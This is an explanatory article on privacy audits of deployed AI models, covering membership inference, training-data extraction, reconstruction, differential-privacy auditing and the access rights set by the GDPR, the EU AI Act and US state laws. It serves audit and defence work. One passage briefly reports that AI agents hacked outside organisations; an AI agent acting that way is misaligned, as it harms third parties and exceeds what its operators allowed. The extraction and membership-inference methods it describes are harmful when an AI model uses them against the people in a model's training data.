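# Auditing deployed AI models for privacy risk: access, black-box and white-box testing, and a standard protocol

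## What a privacy audit of an AI model tests

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model performs well on a collection of examples. Many of these examples contain personal information from patient files, photographs, e-mails, or web pages with names and telephone numbers. Someone who queries or inspects the trained model can sometimes recover part of this information, and a privacy audit is a structured test that estimates how much. Most privacy questions concern deployed models, which customers can use through a product or programming interface.

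In Europe, the results of a privacy audit have legal weight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, so a provider (the organisation that trains or operates a model) may want to show that its model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepts that a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to train it, either directly or through queries. The board asks regulators to weigh evidence that includes internal or external audits and tests of the model's resistance to attack.

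### Why training leaves traces of individuals

Training is meant to make a model generalise, which means handling cases that were not among its training examples. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call by the French data protection authority for organisations to try out its audit software, uses faces to explain how this differs from memorisation. A model that generalises has learned the structure common to human faces and can recognise new ones, while a model that memorises has also retained the particular face of "individual no. 4589". A model that memorises responds differently to records from its training data than to new ones. Its responses to the training records typically show extreme confidence and almost no error, and an attacker can look for that difference.

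CNIL attributes memorisation to overfitting, which happens when a model is too complex or trains too long on too little data, and which good engineering reduces. But *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that large language models memorise passages even after developers remove duplicates from the training text, so overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for memorisation. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, offers one explanation, based on the "long tail" of rare cases in real data. If only one patient in a hospital's records has some unusual condition, the model can learn about that condition only from that patient's record, and its accuracy on similar future patients depends on retaining it. If the theory is right, people with unusual records are the most exposed. However, the theory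 concerns classification, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far such results carry over to typical datasets.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the distinction between memorisation and generalisation. It compares the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the subject, and counts how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode a given record. If the reference model gives a certain e-mail address a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in two, the trained model saves about 19 bits, which count as memorisation. The trained model saves no bits on a correct value for 2<sup>100</sup>, because any model competent at arithmetic could produce it.

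By this measure, GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore store about 3.6 gigabytes, but a recent model of that size was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Morris and colleagues predict from this that most modern language models are trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average item was included. Auditors mostly search for unusual items instead.

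### Four kinds of leakage

**Membership inference** means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with HIV. Anyone who confirms that a person's record was in that dataset learns that the person has HIV. In the simplest test, the auditor submits the record to the model and checks the loss, a numerical measure of the model's error. An unusually low loss suggests that the record was in the training data.

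**Extraction** means getting a model to output passages of its training data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose training text is public. The researchers collected 483 e-mail addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from that text. They prompted each model with up to 80 tokens (words or fragments of words) that preceded the item in the original document, and had it continue with the most likely token at each step. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

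Morris and colleagues object that output alone does not prove memorisation, since a model can also produce a string by generalising. The objection is somewhat plausible for an e-mail address that can be inferred from a name and employer in the preceding text, but much less so for a phone number. The largest model reproduced nearly 20% of the e-mail addresses but no more than 5% of the phone numbers.

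**Reconstruction** means computing a training record, or a close approximation, from the model itself. It works even on models that generate no text or images. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) assumed an attacker who has the weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one. The attacker trains a second neural network to predict the missing record from a model's weights. Against a small photograph classifier, this produced recognisable versions of the missing images. Balle and colleagues concede that such an attacker is unrealistic, but they assume one because a defence that stops it also stops weaker attackers.

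CNIL describes a cruder method, in which the attacker starts from random grey pixels and adjusts them step by step to raise the model's score for "Monsieur Dupont". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes this technique, called model inversion, from true reconstruction, because it produces a typical member of a class and cannot directly recover a training image. But when each class is one person's face, the result can still reveal what that person looks like.

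**Attribute inference** means using the model to fill in an unknown, sensitive field of a partly known training record. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital data from the other fields of their records. An attacker with 5,000 similar records and no access to the model was right about 62 of the 100 patients chosen with most confidence. When the attacker could also query the model, the figure was 60. The model helped only attackers who had little data. With 50 similar records, the figures were 24 without the model, 33 with queries and 50 with access to the model's internals. Even then, much of the gain came from what the model revealed about the population in general. An audit of this kind should therefore compare the attack with the best guess possible without the model.

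*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for language models inferring a user's age or occupation from what the user writes. This is a privacy problem, but it involves no training record, so a test for training-data leakage does not cover it. Such a test also does not cover model extraction, in which an attacker copies the model by querying it. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks through model explanations, model extraction strictly targets the confidentiality of the model, not the privacy of an individual.

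Balle and colleagues rank the kinds of leakage by how much they reveal. Membership inference reveals a single bit, attribute inference recovers part of a record given the rest, and reconstruction recovers the whole record. Anyone who can reconstruct a record accurately can also tell which of two candidate records was in the training data. A model that withstands the strongest membership test therefore withstands accurate reconstruction, which partly explains why so much auditing relies on membership.

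### Reading the error rates

A membership test scores each record, and the auditor flags records that score above a chosen threshold as members. To grade the test, the auditor needs records known to have been in the training data (members) and records known not to have been (non-members). The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

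Take 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members and two invented tests. Assume that each test's scores carry no information beyond the flags.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 100 | 600 |
| Non-members flagged | 1 | 400 |
| True-positive rate | 10% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 40% |
| Accuracy over all 2,000 records | 55% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99% | 60% |

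Test B has higher accuracy and AUC than test A, but four in ten of its flags are wrong, so a person it flags can plausibly deny having been in the data. Test A gives no information about most records but identifies 100 people as members almost with certainty. If the auditor makes test B strict enough to flag only one non-member, it will flag only one or two members.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) ran the simple low-loss test against an image classifier and got an accuracy of 60%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the test found no members. Its accuracy came from identifying non-members. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, while only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss were members. Carlini and colleagues concluded that researchers should report the true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates,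 and the field has largely followed. For example, *LeakBoost* (2026), a newer attack paper, reports AUC only as a supplement.

Two cautions apply even to test A. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% rests on one record, and the true rate could easily be several times higher, so a serious audit needs far more non-members than this. The even split between members and non-members is also artificial. Jebreel and colleagues correct for it with a formula in which *p* is the share of members among the people an attacker might ask about:

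precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

If one person in ten is a member, 92% of test A's flags are correct, compared with 14% of test B's. Jebreel and colleagues require at least 95% of flags to be correct, along with several other conditions, and conclude that published membership attacks on classifiers are weak threats in practice. Their argument is more relevant to how much an outsider could do to a given person than to whether a model has retained individual records. A test on known members can show retention even when an outsider could not exploit the result.

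### Differential privacy

Attacks can only show that a model leaks; a failed attack may just have been a poor one. Differential privacy (DP) approaches the matter from the other side, with a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a training procedure outputs. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, state the standard definition. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by the presence of one record. A randomised training procedure *A* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all such pairs and every set *E* of possible outcomes,

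Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ negligible, no outcome is more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with a person's record as without it. An attacker who started out 50% sure that the record was in the data could never justifiably become more than 73% sure. With ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000, and the guarantee alone ensures very little protection. Developers are still tempted to use large values because the noise that protects records also reduces accuracy. In a 2022 comparison that Modi and colleagues cite, private training on a standard image benchmark reached 60% accuracy at ε of about 1 and needed ε of about 8 to pass 80%, while training without privacy exceeded 99%.

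The definition also limits the error rates of any membership test, since TPR can be at most e<sup>ε</sup> × FPR + δ. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no test can be expected to find more than about 0.3% of members, so test A's 10% would imply a much larger ε. Auditors use this reasoning to derive a lower bound on ε from their results. The guarantee limits what a person's own record adds to the model, but not what the model reveals about similar people. Jayaraman and Evans found that private training did not stop their attribute attacks.

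### Five levels of access

The tests an auditor can run depend on what the auditor can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish five levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor sees | Use in a privacy audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Prompting for passages of training data |
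| Grey-box | Outputs plus some internal values, such as token probabilities | Computing the loss on a suspected member |
| De facto white-box | The results of any analysis of the internals, with no way to copy the weights | Tests on gradients and activations |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients in full | The same tests, on the auditor's own copy |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and deployment details | Drawing up reliable lists of members and non-members |

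Activations are the intermediate values a network computes for a given input, and gradients show how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Outside-the-box access, such as access to the training data, is separate from white-box access. An auditor can have the weights without the training data, or the training data without the weights, and a membership audit needs some access to both the model and the data. How much access to the model an auditor needs is in dispute.

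Researchers use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box inconsistently. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, define white-box access as including the full training dataset and grey-box access as partial knowledge of that dataset. They add that some studies that claim a black-box setting really use a grey-box one. Jayaraman and Evans count a classifier's confidence scores as black-box output. From here on, the three terms describe only the auditor's view of the model, and knowledge of the training data always counts as outside-the-box access. Regardless of what its inventors call it, a test is grey-box if it needs probabilities that the service does not show ordinary users.

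### The model, the system around it and the auditors

A deployed model usually has filters on its inputs and outputs and hidden instructions from the provider, and it may use other software. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with black-box access cannot study these filters separately from the rest of the system. If the system refuses a request for someone's address, the model may not contain the address, or a filter may have blocked it. If a filter blocked it, the address is still in the weights, and changing the filter could expose it.

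Leakage can also come from the system rather than the model. Many services look up documents in a database and add them to the user's question before the model answers. Makhlouf and colleagues tested such services by submitting part of a document as a query and measuring how closely the answer matched the document. A close match indicates that the document is in the database, but it is not evidence that the document was in the training data. The operator can delete a document from the database much more easily than remove its influence from trained weights. An audit report therefore has to specify whether its result concerns the model or the whole system.

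The auditor may be the provider itself, a firm it hires, a regulator or an independent researcher. Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that developers carried out most evaluations of proprietary systems in-house, and that some invited outside auditors but gave them black-box access and limited documentation. Regulators have since begun to build their own tools. CNIL is developing its audit software with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's digital-platform experts at PEReN and the research institute Inria. A provider has full access to its own model, while other auditors have only the access that the provider grants, the law compels or an ordinary account allows.

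## Why outside auditors often cannot run the tests

A leakage test needs six inputs, and the provider controls most of them. Ordinary customers reach a model through an API (an interface that lets outside software send requests to it), which gives them much less than a test needs.

| What the test needs | Who holds it | What an API customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, such as the loss on a chosen record | The provider, which runs the model | Text, and from some services the probabilities of a few likely tokens |
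| Known members and non-members | The provider, which has the training data | Guesses based on public datasets and publication dates |
| The training procedure | The provider | Whatever the provider has published |
| A fixed version of the model | The provider | A version name, with no proof that the weights behind it stay the same |
| Enough queries | The provider, which sets limits and prices | As many as the account and the auditor's budget allow |
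| Permission | The provider for the service, and the law for personal data | The terms of service |

The loss on a record depends on the probability the model assigns to each successive token in it. APIs that return probabilities at all often return them only for text the model generates, so a customer cannot get a record's loss just by submitting the record.

Lists of members and non-members are even harder to replace. A customer may know that a provider used a certain public dataset, but not which documents the provider filtered out. Text written after training ended cannot have been in the training data, but it also covers newer events and uses newer words, so a test that only tells old text from new can look like a successful membership test. Many other audits do not need these lists. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications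 agency, gives the example of a researcher checking an application for unlawful discrimination, who may need only inputs and outputs.

An auditor needs to know the training procedure to train reference models in roughly the same way as the original. Canaries have to go into the data before training, so an auditor who arrives after deployment can use them only if the provider planted some and kept a record. To check a claim of differential privacy, the auditor also needs settings such as the amount of noise and the number of training steps.

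The price of queries is often a smaller obstacle. Suppose a service charges $10 per million tokens and returns the necessary probabilities. Scoring 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members of 500 tokens each takes 10 million tokens and costs $100. An extraction test with 100,000 prompts of 80 tokens, 100 attempts per prompt and 50 tokens of output per attempt takes 1.3 billion tokens and costs $13,000. Reference models are far more expensive, because training a faithful one for a large language model would cost about as much as training the original. Rate limits can also stretch a test over weeks, and if the provider updates the model in that time, the results will combine data from two different models.

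### Why providers refuse access

In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) report that owners of AI systems are reluctant to give outside researchers access because they fear for their users' privacy, the security of their systems and the value of their intellectual property, concerns that Beers and Toner consider legitimate. Studies that went ahead typically required long legal agreements, a secure physical facility or tight limits on the questions asked. How far each concern justifies refusing a privacy test depends on what the test needs.

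Theft of the weights is the gravest risk for a provider, since anyone who copies them has the model, but this risk arises mainly when the weights leave the provider's control. A basic membership test needs only one number per record, and 20,000 such numbers would hardly help anyone rebuild a model with billions of parameters. Full lists of token probabilities are more sensitive because a rival could use them to train an imitation. Tests on gradients and activations require even more access, but secure arrangements can let an auditor run them without being able to copy the weights.

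Trade secrets are a stronger objection to privacy tests than to most others because a membership auditor needs to know what some of the training data was, unlike an auditor who tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A random sample of several thousand members would be enough for many tests, but even that would show roughly how much of the data came from each source, and it might show that the provider had used copyrighted works. Some commenters to NTIA wanted creators and individuals to be able to request access to datasets so that they could find such works or their own personal data. A provider therefore has commercial and legal reasons to keep the list of members private, even if the audit is secure.

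The privacy of the people in the training data is also a concern, because a list of members contains the records that the audit should protect. According to NTIA, researchers usually reduce this risk by collecting less data, obscuring sensitive details before they store it, and following the requirements of ethics boards. Obscuring details works poorly in a membership test, because a record with the patient's name replaced is no longer the one used in training, and its score may change. The concern justifies strict control over who handles the records and where, but it doesn't justify refusing the test, because a refusal leaves the same people exposed to leakage that no outsider has measured.

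Beers and Toner argue that secure audit technology is now mature enough that owners can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. But they note that the audit software they studied has so far let the owner approve or deny every research question. An owner with that veto can still refuse a leakage test without a technical reason.

Some providers are offering more access voluntarily. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove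 a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei wants the evaluators to verify a slowdown in AI development, so the offer may not cover privacy tests. A provider could also easily classify details of its training data as proprietary.

Two experts whom Krywko interviewed had other doubts. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, warned that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may adopt its culture. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, argued that auditors primarily need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. This is plausible for leakage tests, because the engineers who assembled a dataset may be the only people who know which version of a record went into training and how many times it was duplicated.

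### Obstacles on the auditor's side

An extraction test looks much like an attack, so the provider may suspend the auditor's account. NTIA warns that researchers also risk legal claims for infringing copyright, breaking a contract or getting around terms of service and technical controls. The US Supreme Court's interpretation of the main federal anti-hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) may have narrowed this risk, but NTIA found that independent researchers still feared being sued.

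Several of the agency's commenters proposed a safe harbour, a rule that would shield AI risk research from such liability. Beers and Toner support one that also protects auditors from account suspension, and they want legislation requiring owners to comply with important research they would otherwise decline. Privacy auditors would need both, because a safe harbour would protect them when they run extraction prompts but would not give them loss values or identify training records.

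Expertise is also scarce. *PANAME* (2025), the French regulator CNIL's announcement of a project to build shared audit software, describes research on privacy attacks as abundant but scattered. Most of the published code is meant for academic experiments, and companies would need to develop it significantly before using it in production.

In Europe, testing a model for personal data is itself processing of personal data, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes collecting, storing and using data. The auditor therefore needs a legal basis for holding a list of members, submitting it to a model and keeping any personal data the model returns. A private auditor would probably rely on "legitimate interest", for which the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real; the processing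 must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose; and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the auditor's interest.

An auditor can easily defend measuring leakage as a legitimate interest, but may find it harder to show that using real records is necessary. Invented canaries are less intrusive, so the auditor should be able to explain why they would not work, for example because the provider finished training without planting any. Using health data or other sensitive categories requires a further exception, such as the one for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The board stresses that public accessibility alone does not satisfy that exception.

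Testing through a live service also discloses the records to its provider. A hospital that wanted to know whether a chatbot's model was trained on its patient files would have to send parts of those files to the company that runs the chatbot. If the company trains on customers' inputs, the test could even add records that were not used to train the current model to the next model's training data.

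### What data protection law allows

The EDPB adopted its opinion in December 2024, after the Irish data protection authority asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For a model to qualify, leakage must be very unlikely "for any data subject", meaning every person in the training data. A low average risk is therefore not enough, and a test that identifies even a few people with near certainty is evidence against anonymity.

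The board also wants the evaluation to consider direct access to the model, which measures applied to its outputs may not protect against. A clean black-box result is therefore incomplete evidence, particularly for a model whose weights anyone can download. Regulators may accept different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only a company's employees can use.

The attacks that the board says providers could test against include membership and attribute inference, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. Passing such tests shows resistance only to the attacks that the tester tried. The board also recommends that regulators look for the test results and records of who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. It recommends that they look for the ratio of training data to parameters too, because this affects how much of the data a model could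 have memorised.

The provider must produce this evidence. If a regulator cannot confirm from it that the provider took effective measures to make the model anonymous, the regulator may find that the provider breached its GDPR duty to demonstrate compliance. But the opinion is guidance for regulators and gives independent auditors no right to see or test anything.

Article 58 of the GDPR gives national data protection authorities the power to demand access. They can carry out data protection audits, order a company to provide any information they need for their work, and obtain access to personal data, premises and data-processing equipment. Leakage of personal data is within their remit. A provider cannot avoid an investigation just by declaring its finished model anonymous, because it processed personal data when it trained the model. In principle, an authority could therefore obtain every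 technical input in the table above, including the list of members.

Authorities can also act on what they find. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists the measures available when a developer has trained a model unlawfully: fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of part or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model. In 2023, the Italian authority used Article 58 to temporarily stop OpenAI from processing the data of users in Italy. But there seems to be no public case of an authority using its powers to run membership or extraction tests on a provider's weights and training records. The law gives regulators enough access for a thorough privacy audit, so the limits are more likely to be staff, tools and priorities.

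### What the EU AI Act allows

The AI Act gives the European Commission separate powers over general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance if the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can fine a provider that does not give access.

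*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request source code, weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It may also require the provider to disable logs that would record the evaluation, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and prepare the model for them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any ownership or staff the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between them from at least the previous 12 months.

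This list does not mention training data. The list is open-ended, but the provider's duty concerns elements of "the general-purpose AI model", and a provider could dispute that a dataset is one of them. The AI Office might therefore obtain full white-box access and still need a separate request for information to learn which records the model was trained on.

The grounds for an evaluation also don't cover privacy leakage well. Providers of general-purpose models have duties on technical documentation and copyright, and must publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so a leak affecting a very large number of people might qualify, but memorisation of a few hundred medical records probably would not.

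The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which lets them demonstrate compliance partly through external evaluations. The provider appoints the evaluators, so the code gives outsiders no right to insist on a test. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include leakage of training data. The AI Office has been consulting experts on what qualifications and independence to require of evaluators, according to the Commission's invitation to a workshop.

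Until August 2026, the Commission needed providers' consent to access their models. In May, Agence Europe (2026) reported that OpenAI intended to give the Commission access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to give access to its Mythos system. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

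The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how people's use of the models is monitored. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still described the Commission's action against the two companies as questioning. The AI Office does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, on privacy or any other subject. The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance.

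Article 74 of the Act comes closer to what a membership test needs. It entitles national market surveillance authorities to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring. But the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

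Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives independent researchers a right to test a model. The EU has created a comparable right in the Digital Services Act, which, as NTIA points out, requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data in certain cases.

### What US state laws require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

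The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The company may forbid the auditor to copy or remove them, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and give the state's emergency management agency and attorney general access on request. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

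This audit does not cover privacy leakage. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk that a model will reproduce the medical records of a million patients would not meet this definition, so the auditor would have no reason under the law to ask for members and non-members of the training set.

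California and Virginia have so far legislated more about auditors than about access. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on several of the bills, summarises them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent auditors, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on audit standards. Its companion, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A researcher who offers leakage tests in California may have to register first, depending on how broadly the state applies the term "AI audit", but registering would not give them a right to the data and scores that the tests require.

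## How test results become a measure of leakage

To get a number that a regulator can compare with a provider's claim, an auditor usually uses the scores and the list of members to calculate a lower bound on ε, the limit in the definition of differential privacy. If a provider claims that ε is 2 and an audit shows with 95% confidence that it is at least 3, the claim is probably wrong. Such contradictions have led auditors to bugs in privacy software. The bound is also useful when a provider never promised differential privacy, because a high value shows that single records had a large effect on the model.

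### Training with and without one record

The older way to obtain a bound follows the definition directly. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, describe it as the multi-run protocol. The auditor takes a fixed dataset and one canary, then trains many models on the dataset with the canary and many without it, using fresh random noise each time. Each model gets a score, such as its loss on the canary, and the auditor flags the models whose scores suggest that they saw it. Here the true-positive rate is the share of flagged models among those trained with the canary, and the false-positive rate is the share among those trained without it. Because differential privacy caps TPR at e<sup>ε</sup> × FPR + δ, the two rates imply

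ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the auditor trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without, and flags 250 of the first group and 10 of the second. The true-positive rate is 50% and the false-positive rate is 2%, so with a negligible δ the formula gives a bound of ln 25, or about 3.2. But both rates are estimates from a limited number of models. To be 95% confident in the bound, the auditor has to use the lowest plausible true-positive rate, 45.5%, and the highest plausible false-positive rate, 3.65%, which reduces the bound to 2.5.

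This method is too expensive for large models. Even if the test never makes a mistake, the auditor needs about 200 models of each kind to show that ε is at least 4. With fewer, the auditor cannot rule out a false-positive rate above e<sup>−4</sup>, or 1.8%.

### One training run with many canaries

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single model instead of many models. Its audit has five steps.

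1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries, for example 1,000 photographs with deliberately wrong labels, and tosses a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The provider trains one model on the selected canaries and its ordinary data.
3. The auditor computes a score for every canary, including those left out. The simplest score is the loss with its sign reversed.
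4. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest were not. For the canaries in between, the auditor may abstain, which makes the remaining guesses more accurate.
5. The auditor compares the guesses with the coin tosses and counts the correct ones.

The coin tosses are what allow the auditor to convert this count into a bound. Before anyone looks at the model, the odds that a given canary was included are exactly 1 to 1. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, the trained model is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely to have arisen with the canary as without it. Looking at the model can therefore move the odds to at most e<sup>ε</sup> to 1, so the probability that a guess is correct is at most

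e<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>)

Steinke and colleagues prove that the limit applies to each guess even when the auditor knows which of the other guesses were right. If the auditor makes *r* guesses, the chance of getting at least *v* right is therefore no greater than the chance of at least *v* successes in a binomial distribution with *r* trials and success probability e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>). The limit is slightly looser when δ is above zero.

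### What 90 correct guesses out of 100 prove

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are correct. The naive estimate sets e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) equal to 0.9, which gives e<sup>ε</sup> = 9 and ε = ln 9, or about 2.2. But a lucky auditor could also get 90 right on a somewhat more private model. The auditor therefore rules out only the values of ε that would make a result this good too unlikely. If each guess has an 83.6% chance of being correct, the binomial distribution gives 90 or more correct guesses a probability of only 5%. This rules out every ε below ln(0.836/0.164), so the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 1.63.

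The same calculation gives the other rows of the table below. The case of 75 correct guesses is also a worked example in the full version of *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*.

| Correct guesses | Naive estimate of ε | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 58 of 100 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 75 of 100 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 1.63 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| 100 of 100 | No limit | 3.49 |

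More canaries bring the bound closer to the naive estimate and raise the highest bound the audit can reach. With 100 guesses, even a perfect score proves only that ε is at least 3.5, so an audit of this size could never contradict a claim of ε = 4.

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure, not the result for any particular model. If auditors used the procedure on many models, the bound would exceed the true ε in at most 5% of cases.

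Steinke and colleagues tried the method with 5,000 canaries on image classifiers trained with differential privacy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For theoretical limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 when the auditor could watch every training step. The bounds were weaker when the auditor had only the final model's loss. At the loosest limit, 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

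The calculation is valid only if the auditor decides how many guesses to make before seeing which number gives the best result. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers and reported the best result, which is common practice, and called the effect a "minor issue". Dorseuil and colleagues have since shown that the effect can be serious. They recalculated the results of earlier audits and found that the uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower.

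An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one part of the results and computing the bound on the rest, or by using a higher confidence level for each attempt. If the 90 correct guesses were the best of ten attempts with different settings, the simplest correction requires 99.5% confidence for each attempt, which lowers the bound from 1.63 to 1.37. A provider accused of breaking a privacy promise should therefore ask how many settings the auditor tried.

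### Why outsiders cannot do this to a finished model

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods to medical studies. Training many models with and without a record is like a randomised trial where the treatment is including the record in the training data. The one-run audit is a randomised trial whose participants affect one another, because all the canaries influence the same model. Testing a finished model is an observational study, like comparing people who chose to take a drug with people who did not.

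An outsider who arrives after training cannot use coin tosses to choose the training records, because the provider has already selected them based on their date, source and quality. Someone who has never seen the model might therefore guess membership correctly far more than half the time, and the limit of e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) no longer holds. Retraining with canaries would make the limit valid again, but an outsider who could afford to retrain would learn only about the new model.

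### Zero-Run auditing

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this situation. The auditor starts with two fixed sets of records, one of known members and one of known non-members. For a language model, the members could be Wikipedia pages from before the training date, and the non-members could be later pages or synthetic text that resembles the members.

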